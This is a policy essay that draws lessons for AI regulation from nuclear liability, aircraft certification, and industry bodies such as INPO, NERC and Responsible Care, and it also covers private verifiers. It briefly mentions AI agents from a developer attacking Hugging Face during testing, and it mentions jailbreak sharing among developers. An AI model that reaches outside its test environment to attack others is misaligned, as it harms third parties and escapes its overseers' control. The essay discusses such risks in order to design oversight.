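Channelling liability to the operator means that victims know whom to sue. It also means that dozens of suppliers don't have to insure against the same accident, which would use up insurers' limited capital. Suppliers insist on channelling too. In 2010 India gave operators a right to recover money from the makers of defective equipment. Foreign reactor companies largely stayed away, and India dropped that right in December 2025.

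The objection is that a supplier who doesn't pay for accidents has less reason to prevent them. Nuclear regulators partly make up for this by examining the design themselves and requiring the operator to check its suppliers.

In the United States, victims of a nuclear accident can sue a supplier, but under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator's cover pays for anyone who is liable. In 2024, Congress extended the act to the end of 2065. The amounts below date from the adjustments of 2023 and 2024. The second layer of cover is adjusted for inflation every five years, and the next adjustment is due in 2028.

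| Layer | Who pays | Maximum for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| First | The operator's private insurers | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all large reactors, after the accident | About $166 million per reactor, or $15.8 billion from 95 reactors |
| Beyond that | Nobody in advance; Congress decides what to do | Not fixed |

The second layer is a basic charge of $158 million per reactor plus a 5% surcharge for claims and legal costs. Owners would pay only after an accident, and no more than about $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the basic charge would take more than six years. Sharing the liability gives every owner a reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country, and that worry is one of the pressures behind the industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operators.

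Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for the worst American nuclear accident, at Three Mile Island, well within the first layer of cover. Japanese law had required TEPCO to arrange cover of 120 billion yen for the Fukushima site, but compensation has exceeded 10 trillion yen, more than 80 times the required cover and several times the entire American pool. The Japanese government had to provide the financing.

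Critics therefore call the American limit a subsidy, because the public carries the risk above about $16.3 billion. Supporters reply that private companies wouldn't build reactors without a limit, and that victims would get little from a bankrupt operator anyway. Both points can be true. Operators have another reason to be careful, because an accident can destroy their plant. The reactor damaged at Three Mile Island had been in commercial service for only three months.

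### What each arrangement asks of the regulator

| Arrangement | The regulator's work | Staff | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated certification | Decide what to delegate; check designees and their findings | About 45 for Boeing's 1,500 designees | Enough to recognise a dangerous new feature in someone else's documents |
| A licence before starting | Review the operator's safety analysis; inspect the plant for decades | About 2,800 at the NRC in 2024, for some 95 reactors and other uses of radioactive material | Enough to find mistakes in the analysis |
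| Channelled liability with compulsory cover | Confirm that the cover exists and is large enough | Very few | How large the losses could be |

A regulator that delegates checks to companies needs fewer staff, but those staff still need expertise. An FAA engineer who sees only a summary may need more experience than one who does the whole analysis, because they have to guess what the summary leaves out. Only six of the 24 engineers in the FAA's Boeing office were senior. The NRC can ask for the underlying calculations and normally keeps at least two inspectors at each site, but this is expensive and slow. Compulsory insurance needs the fewest people, but it prevents accidents only if insurers or owners use their financial leverage to demand precautions.

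The EU's AI Office has far fewer staff than the NRC and would soon fall behind if it tried to review every major model the way the NRC reviews a reactor. If it relied on developers' employees to review models, it would have the same problem as the FAA, but with fewer engineers of its own who understood the product.

### The case for and against the comparison with AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. The usual objections to the comparison are that AI has many more uses, that software is harder to detect than nuclear material, and that private companies lead AI development. Critics add that AI changes quickly and that people disagree about its dangers. Most of these objections concern weapons and international inspections, so they are weaker objections to licensing AI the way a country licenses nuclear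 power stations.

A more damaging objection is that building a general-purpose model is more like "growing brains or biological cells" than building aeroplanes or power plants, a view that Touzet and colleagues quote. Engineers can often predict from a pump's design how it will fail, but developers have no comparable blueprint of a model, so they can't offer the kind of proof that nuclear regulators expect.

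Kroll and colleagues argue that older lessons still apply to AI, even if it is new. They note that ordinary software and machinery have also surprised their designers, and that in many disasters somebody knew of the hazard and didn't act. The Boeing 737 MAX supports their argument, because understanding its fatal flaw required no advanced mathematics. Hatz also argues that a comparison can be useful where the two cases differ, because the differences show which policies would fail.

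Each side has a point about a different stage of a model's life. The nuclear comparison works fairly well while a company is training a model or testing it internally, because one company controls the work and knows where the computers are. A regulator could give that company prime responsibility and require it to prove, before a test starts, that AI agents can't reach the public internet. Engineers can check network controls without understanding everything about the model. A requirement like this might have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face.

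After a model is released, aviation is the closer comparison. The developer and the software company resemble the manufacturer, the utility resembles the airline, and the operator on shift resembles the pilot. But an airliner carries people and cargo between airports, while the same model may write letters in one office and plan chlorine doses in another, so no developer could test it for every use. The certificate would have to cover a particular system doing a particular job, such as an agent scheduling one utility's pumps, and the utility would need a new certificate before connecting that agent to the chlorine controls.

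AI models also change faster than aircraft or reactors. Boeing produced a dozen new versions of the 737 in 50 years, while an AI developer may release several models in one year. The NRC could take years to review one reactor design, but a model would be out of date before such a review ended. A rule about which changes need approval would help more. A developer could rerun an agreed set of tests after every update and ask the regulator for approval only when a result crossed a limit set in advance. Nuclear power's standard of a "minimal" increase in risk would be hard to apply to AI, because a small amount of extra training can change a model's behaviour in ways nobody was looking for.

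The MAX also shows the risk of approving a product through a series of small changes. The FAA assessed it as an amended version of an aircraft first certified in 1967 and never required a complete new certification. Of 14 recommendations, the Department of Transportation OIG still lists two as open, and one of those is to update the rule for such changes. An AI regulator that approved only the changes between versions could end up with a model that nobody had assessed as a whole.

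An AI model can be easier or harder to repair than an aircraft, depending on who holds the copies. Boeing had to have each aircraft modified separately, but a developer can correct a model on its own servers for every customer at once. If customers have downloaded the model, the developer may have no way to reach them. The FAA can enforce a repair order because it knows who owns each aircraft and can ground it. Regulators could keep a similar, fairly short register of AI agents that control essential services, but not of everyone who has copied a model's weights.

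Channelled liability is harder to apply to AI, because AI has no obvious equivalent of the nuclear operator. The water utility runs the site, but making it alone liable would protect the developer from paying for its own mistakes. Hatz cites a proposal by Trout that uses nuclear law as a precedent for liability in AI catastrophes. Making the developer alone liable would suit a harm that begins in its own laboratory. For the chlorine failure, it would leave the utility little financial reason to calibrate its sensors, unless the developer could recover money from a careless utility.

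A shared pool would also work differently for AI developers. If five developers had to provide the $15.8 billion that 95 reactors provide, each would owe about $3.2 billion. The largest companies might be able to afford that, but it could bankrupt a smaller one, and a flaw common to several models could make all the contributors liable at once. Developers also need a financial penalty more than nuclear operators do, because an accident destroys a reactor but would leave other copies of an AI model running.

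Regulators will probably have to delegate some work to developers, since few people outside these companies understand the largest models. Hatz describes proposals to let private auditors check a developer's management and security while public bodies carry out the tests most critical to safety. If developers' employees do any of the official work, the regulator should choose them, speak to them without their managers present and require them to report test results that contradict the company's assumptions. The regulator also needs enough experienced staff to repeat some of the tests, starting with those the company's case depends on.

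## Industry bodies and self-regulation

The owners of American nuclear reactors share the cost of a serious accident at any plant, so each has a reason to check on the others. They have done this through an industry body since 1979. AI developers have a similar reason to check on each other, because a disaster caused by one company's model would probably bring stricter rules for all of them.

An industry body can share information among its members, write standards for them, and inspect and punish them. Many bodies only share information and write standards, because these activities are inexpensive and rarely offend a member.

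Some invented numbers show the limits of that. Six developers are each considering a safeguard that costs $10 million a year. Each safeguard saves its owner $3 million a year in expected losses, and saves each of the other five $3 million as well, because the public would blame the whole industry for an accident. If all six install it, each company gains $18 million and pays $10 million, which leaves it $8 million better off. A company that skips the safeguard while the others install it gains $15 million and pays nothing. Members therefore have a financial reason to skip it unless

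chance that the body catches an offender × penalty > $7 million

A written standard changes neither number. If inspections caught half the offenders, the penalty would have to exceed $14 million, which could be a fine, lost business or a higher insurance premium. Sharing information can also help by making the safeguard cheaper. If it cost less than $3 million, every company would install it out of self-interest.

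### What today's AI bodies do

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told Congress in June that it was an industry-supported non-profit with six members: the four founders, Amazon and Meta. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced models. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives jailbreaks, ways of getting round a model's safeguards, as one example of a flaw.

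The Frontier Model Forum says in its *Progress Update* that its members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The exchange is confidential, so outsiders can't tell what a member held back.

The Frontier Model Forum also gives research grants and publishes technical reports on developers' safety frameworks. Its *Annual Report* (2025) describes the forum's mission as identifying best practices and standards, supporting science and sharing information. The mission does not include inspecting or punishing members.

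Sharing information with other companies is different from reporting an incident to a government. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a workshop in May, describes information sharing as a continuous exchange for learning and prevention, and incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated public body. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) warned that month that a mechanism that mixes the two may suit neither purpose.

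If the imaginary water utility's agent relied on a drifting chlorine sensor, the utility might tell WaterISAC, which warns other water companies, and the model's developer might tell the forum's five other members. Neither body has a duty to pass the warning to the other, so the software companies that build water agents might never hear of it.

Information sharing can also serve members' commercial interests. In April, Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to share information about Chinese competitors that extract results from their models. Stopping this extraction protects the three companies' revenue and may also slow the spread of dangerous capabilities.

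European standards committees have more legal influence, though they don't inspect anyone either. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, run a joint committee called JTC 21 that writes the technical standards for the AI Act. Once the European Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it, the law presumes that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers. National authorities inspect companies and issue fines.

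The committee missed its first deadline, in April 2025. Its first draft for the act, on quality management, went out for public comment that October. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, found that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies. Companies employ many of the people who understand the subject, but a committee like this may also write requirements that its members' employers already meet.

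| Body | What it does | Output by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Shares information; recommends good practice | Sharing agreement, technical reports, research grants |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Writes standards for the AI Act | Work that came too late for the act's original date of August 2026 |
| ISO/IEC committee on AI | Writes international standards | ISO/IEC 42001 and others |
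| MLCommons, an engineering consortium | Builds shared tests | AILuminate, which grades chatbots' answers to hazardous requests |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Would write standards and certify auditors | Still a plan in September |

The last body in the table began as a proposal for a stronger body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private organisation funded by brokerage firms, nearly all of which must join by law. It writes rules, examines its members, and can fine them or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it.

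Under Hassabis's plan, developers would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Submission would be voluntary at first and later required to release a model in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

The federal part was then dropped. Citing a report in The Information, Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and that the three companies decided to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch by early 2027. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, published on a Chinese news site, 李 adds that Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, and that the working group hadn't decided whether the new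 body would test models itself.

Stan reports that nobody has set out the new authority's enforcement powers. Without legal backing, it could expel a company but could not stop it from selling its models. By contrast, a broker that FINRA expels generally has to stop trading with the public.

### The Paris Call

Governments and companies made joint promises in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gave the first list of signatories, with six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft,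 Mistral AI and OpenAI. Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, appears only on the first list.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although the US Treasury secretary joined the discussions, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The most concrete promise is that developers will build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, before a model is released. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

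Other promises are much weaker. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but the declaration doesn't specify who decides when that is. The signatories only recognise the value of better incident reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The declaration sets no deadlines, common limits on risk or penalties. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked teeth.

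The declaration also holds everyone in AI responsible according to their role, but its specific commitments apply to governments and developers. It sets out no actions for someone like a utility manager.

Sixteen companies, and later 20, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul in May 2024. They promised, among other things, to publish a safety framework by February 2025. By the end of 2025, the evaluation group METR had counted 12 companies with such a framework. The public deadline evidently led some companies to act, but the others faced no penalty.

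### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Nine months after the accident, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operators (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

About every two years, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each US nuclear plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes INPO staff and workers from other plants, who know where people cut corners and who take good ideas back to their own plants. The team watches operators at work and compares the plant with the best in the industry, a higher standard than the law requires. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

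INPO gives its rating of a plant to the company's chief executive but not to the public, so people living near a badly rated plant can't find out about the rating. Confidentiality makes it easier for staff to admit problems, since their words are less likely to end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can read INPO's reports, but in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed it to withhold from the public the ones INPO had supplied voluntarily.

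INPO gets much of its power from an annual meeting at which its president tells chief executives how each plant has done. The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), described how embarrassed executives were to get a poor result in front of their peers. They also had a stake in the safety of one another's plants, because a second accident might have ended nuclear power in the United States.

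A poor rating also costs the operator money. The operators own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants. It requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. The ratings matter to the insurer because the other members pay for a careless plant's losses.

Peer pressure wasn't always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the company changed little until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down in March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Early the next year INPO sent the company's board a scathing assessment, and the company's president and chairman soon left.

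American reactors have run far better since INPO began. They produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and around 90% by the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. Not all of this improvement is due to INPO, because regulators tightened their rules over the same period, and owners closed some of the worst plants. Every operator had joined, so there are no non-members to compare with members. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving a lining less than a centimetre thick to hold back the pressure. Both INPO and the regulator had inspected the plant while the hole was growing.

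### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association for chemical companies adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988 and required its members to take part. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as process safety and pollution prevention. Members reported their own progress, and through the 1990s the association didn't require outside checks or expel anyone for breaking the codes.

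*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They followed about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic releases that plants must report to the federal government and giving more weight to more poisonous chemicals. Since large plants normally release more than small ones, they estimated the expected releases for a plant of each size and industry, and measured how far above or below that each plant was.

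Members' plants improved more slowly than those of non-members. Companies that polluted more than their industry's norm were also more likely to join, perhaps because they had more need to improve their reputations. The study doesn't prove that the programme slowed improvement, since companies chose whether to join and those that did may have differed in other ways.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001, and tried to separate the effect of Responsible Care from companies' reasons for joining. They estimated that the programme raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it, while pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year. Members could apparently benefit from the programme's reputation without paying for cleaner equipment.

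In a companion study, the same researchers found the opposite for accidents. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. One likely explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while pollution harms its neighbours. In the terms of the six developers, companies needed only good advice when a safeguard saved them more money than it cost.

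An AI industry body without inspections or penalties could work in the same uneven way. Developers would probably follow its advice on preventing theft of their models, because they would bear the loss themselves, but they would have less reason to follow a costly standard on preventing harm to a water company's customers.

The chemical association began requiring outside certification in 2005. Penalties also affect who joins. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade associations' programmes and found that the paper industry's, which did expel members, tended to attract cleaner companies, while Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, attracted dirtier ones.

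### Electricity, where a regulator enforces the industry's rules

American power companies tried voluntary standards for almost 40 years. After a blackout in 1965 they created a council, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to write rules for keeping the grid stable. On 14 August 2003 power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the local utility hadn't trimmed. The utility's alarm system had failed, so its operators didn't realise what was happening, and some 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The official investigation found several violations of NERC's voluntary standards and recommended making them compulsory. Congress did so in 2005, and the first 83 compulsory standards took effect in June 2007.

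A new standard now goes through these steps:

1. A team made up largely of industry engineers drafts it and answers public comments.
2. Companies and other interested groups vote. NERC weights the votes by sector, so that the many small generators, say, can't outvote everyone else, and the standard needs a two-thirds majority.
3. NERC's board, whose members must be independent of the industry, adopts it.
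4. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves it or sends it back. FERC can't write the standard itself, but it can order NERC to deal with a particular problem.
5. Regional bodies audit the companies and propose penalties, which FERC can review.

The law originally allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and adjustments for inflation have raised the maximum to more than $1.5 million. Florida Power & Light paid $25 million over a 2008 blackout.

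The industry can move quickly when FERC sets a deadline. After gunmen damaged a substation in California in 2013, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a physical security standard, and NERC met the deadline. Without that pressure, the companies that vote on a rule can delay it. In February 2011 a cold spell shut down power plants in Texas, and staff at FERC and NERC recommended better protection against freezing. NERC issued a voluntary guideline. Ten years later a worse freeze cut power to more than 4 million homes and businesses in Texas and killed over 200 people. FERC approved the first mandatory cold-weather standards that August.

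NERC also investigates events in which no one broke a rule. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in Virginia caused data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts to switch to their own backup supplies almost at once. NERC published a review so that grid operators elsewhere could prepare. It was better placed to warn the rest of the country than any single data centre or power company.

### What an AI body could copy

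INPO and NERC send inspectors who know the work, and a company that ignores them can face consequences. Each is also backed by a public regulator that can act on its own. Responsible Care had neither inspectors nor a credible threat of consequences during the years researchers studied. The comparison covers only three industries, which differ in many other ways, but it is consistent with the calculation for the six developers.

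AI developers, like nuclear operators, are few and share a reputation. However, most nuclear utilities in 1979 had local monopolies, so they could teach another utility to run a reactor better without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and may not want a rival's engineer to spend two weeks in their laboratory. An AI version of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations would need its own permanent inspectors, who would be banned for a long period from joining a competitor of any developer they had inspected.

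An arrangement like NERC's would suit AI agents in essential services, because power and water engineers know things that a regulator doesn't. They could draft a standard for testing a stop command, for example, and the regulator could approve and enforce it. The Texas freeze is a good reason to let the regulator set deadlines and write a temporary rule if the industry misses one.

### Licensed private verifiers

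Governments could also license competing private verifiers to check AI companies. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call this a regulatory market. The government first sets a required result, such as a limit on how often a water agent may recommend a dangerous dose. It then licenses verifiers that can show their methods achieve that result. AI companies must hire one of these verifiers. The government checks the verifiers' work and withdraws the licences of those that fail.

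A private verifier can pay higher salaries than a ministry and change its tests without waiting for parliament. Competition should also reward a verifier that finds a cheaper way to achieve the same safety. But the government still needs staff who can tell whether a verifier has achieved that safety, which for rare disasters is nearly as hard as doing the tests.

In a weaker version, companies choose whether to hire an independent verification organisation, and the law rewards those that pass. The non-profit Fathom has promoted this idea in the United States. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have let the state designate such organisations and given the developers they certified some protection in lawsuits over injury and property damage. It didn't pass that year. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act includes such a licensing scheme. An American developer can hire a verifier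 today, but neither law gives it protection from lawsuits in return.

The European Union already has licensed private verifiers, called notified bodies. National governments designate them, and the AI Act requires their approval for certain high-risk systems, mainly in products such as medical devices. They would not review the water agent, which its own provider checks. Companies also don't yet need notified bodies' approval under the act, because the high-risk rules have been postponed.

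### Capture, competition law and the laxest verifier

Private rule-makers may serve the companies they are supposed to regulate. In the 1970s, an official of McDonnell & Miller, which dominated the American market for a boiler safety device, sat on the committee that interpreted the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. After Hydrolevel brought out a competing device, the official helped arrange a letter from the society implying that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff showed the letter to customers. Hydrolevel sued, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law.

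Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, has similar fears about the three companies' plan and accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to his largest competitors writing them.

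The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests spending the industry's money on shared testing equipment and keeping it out of the process that defines "safe" and "tested". This would address the conflict of interest but not the shortage of experts without ties to a developer. FINRA requires public members to outnumber industry members on its board. The article warns that this safeguard may not last, because public members can also acquire conflicts.

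Others disagree about whether a private body should have the main role. Steele (2026), writing for the Roosevelt Institute, argues from the history of finance that self-regulation can do a narrow job but can't replace public oversight. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control. NERC's arrangement partly addresses both concerns, since the industry supplies the expertise and FERC is an independent commission whose decisions companies can challenge in court.

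Competition law limits what developers may agree among themselves. Telling a rival about a jailbreak carries little legal risk, because it doesn't raise prices or hold back products. An agreement to delay releases is much riskier, since companies that agree to restrict supply look like a cartel even when their motive is safety. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill in July 2026 with a narrow exemption for laboratories that share information about threats. An exemption that narrow would not cover a joint slowdown. A regulator could order a slowdown under a statute, and the companies would then not need an agreement.

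If verifiers compete for business, companies may choose whichever one is easiest to please. Victor Bennett and colleagues (2013) studied about 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State, where private garages do the testing. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars, and a garage that failed a car was more likely to lose the customer.

The EU's notified bodies have had the same problem. A French company, PIP, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone until regulators stopped it in 2010. A German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had approved its quality system and visited the factory repeatedly, but PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. The EU later required unannounced inspections of medical device manufacturers.

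Supporters of licensing reply that the government can punish leniency by withdrawing licences, and that planted flaws can help identify lenient verifiers. Suppose the regulator secretly sends each verifier a water agent with ten known flaws, and the pass mark is eight. If careful verifiers find each flaw 90% of the time and lax ones 50%, about 93% of careful verifiers would keep their licences, compared with about 5% of lax ones. This works only if the verifiers can't recognise the test and the planted flaws resemble real ones.

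The regulator could also assign verifiers at random, as Gujarat did with its pollution auditors. Random assignment removes verifiers' reason to please the customer, but it also removes much of the competition that was supposed to make them better. Governments could keep some of that competition by giving more assignments to verifiers that find more of the planted flaws.

Protection from lawsuits needs the most caution. If a certificate blocks claims, people who fall ill from the water after a careless approval can't sue. A court could instead treat the certificate as evidence that the developer took care, and let the victims respond by showing that the verifier never tested the agent with a faulty sensor.
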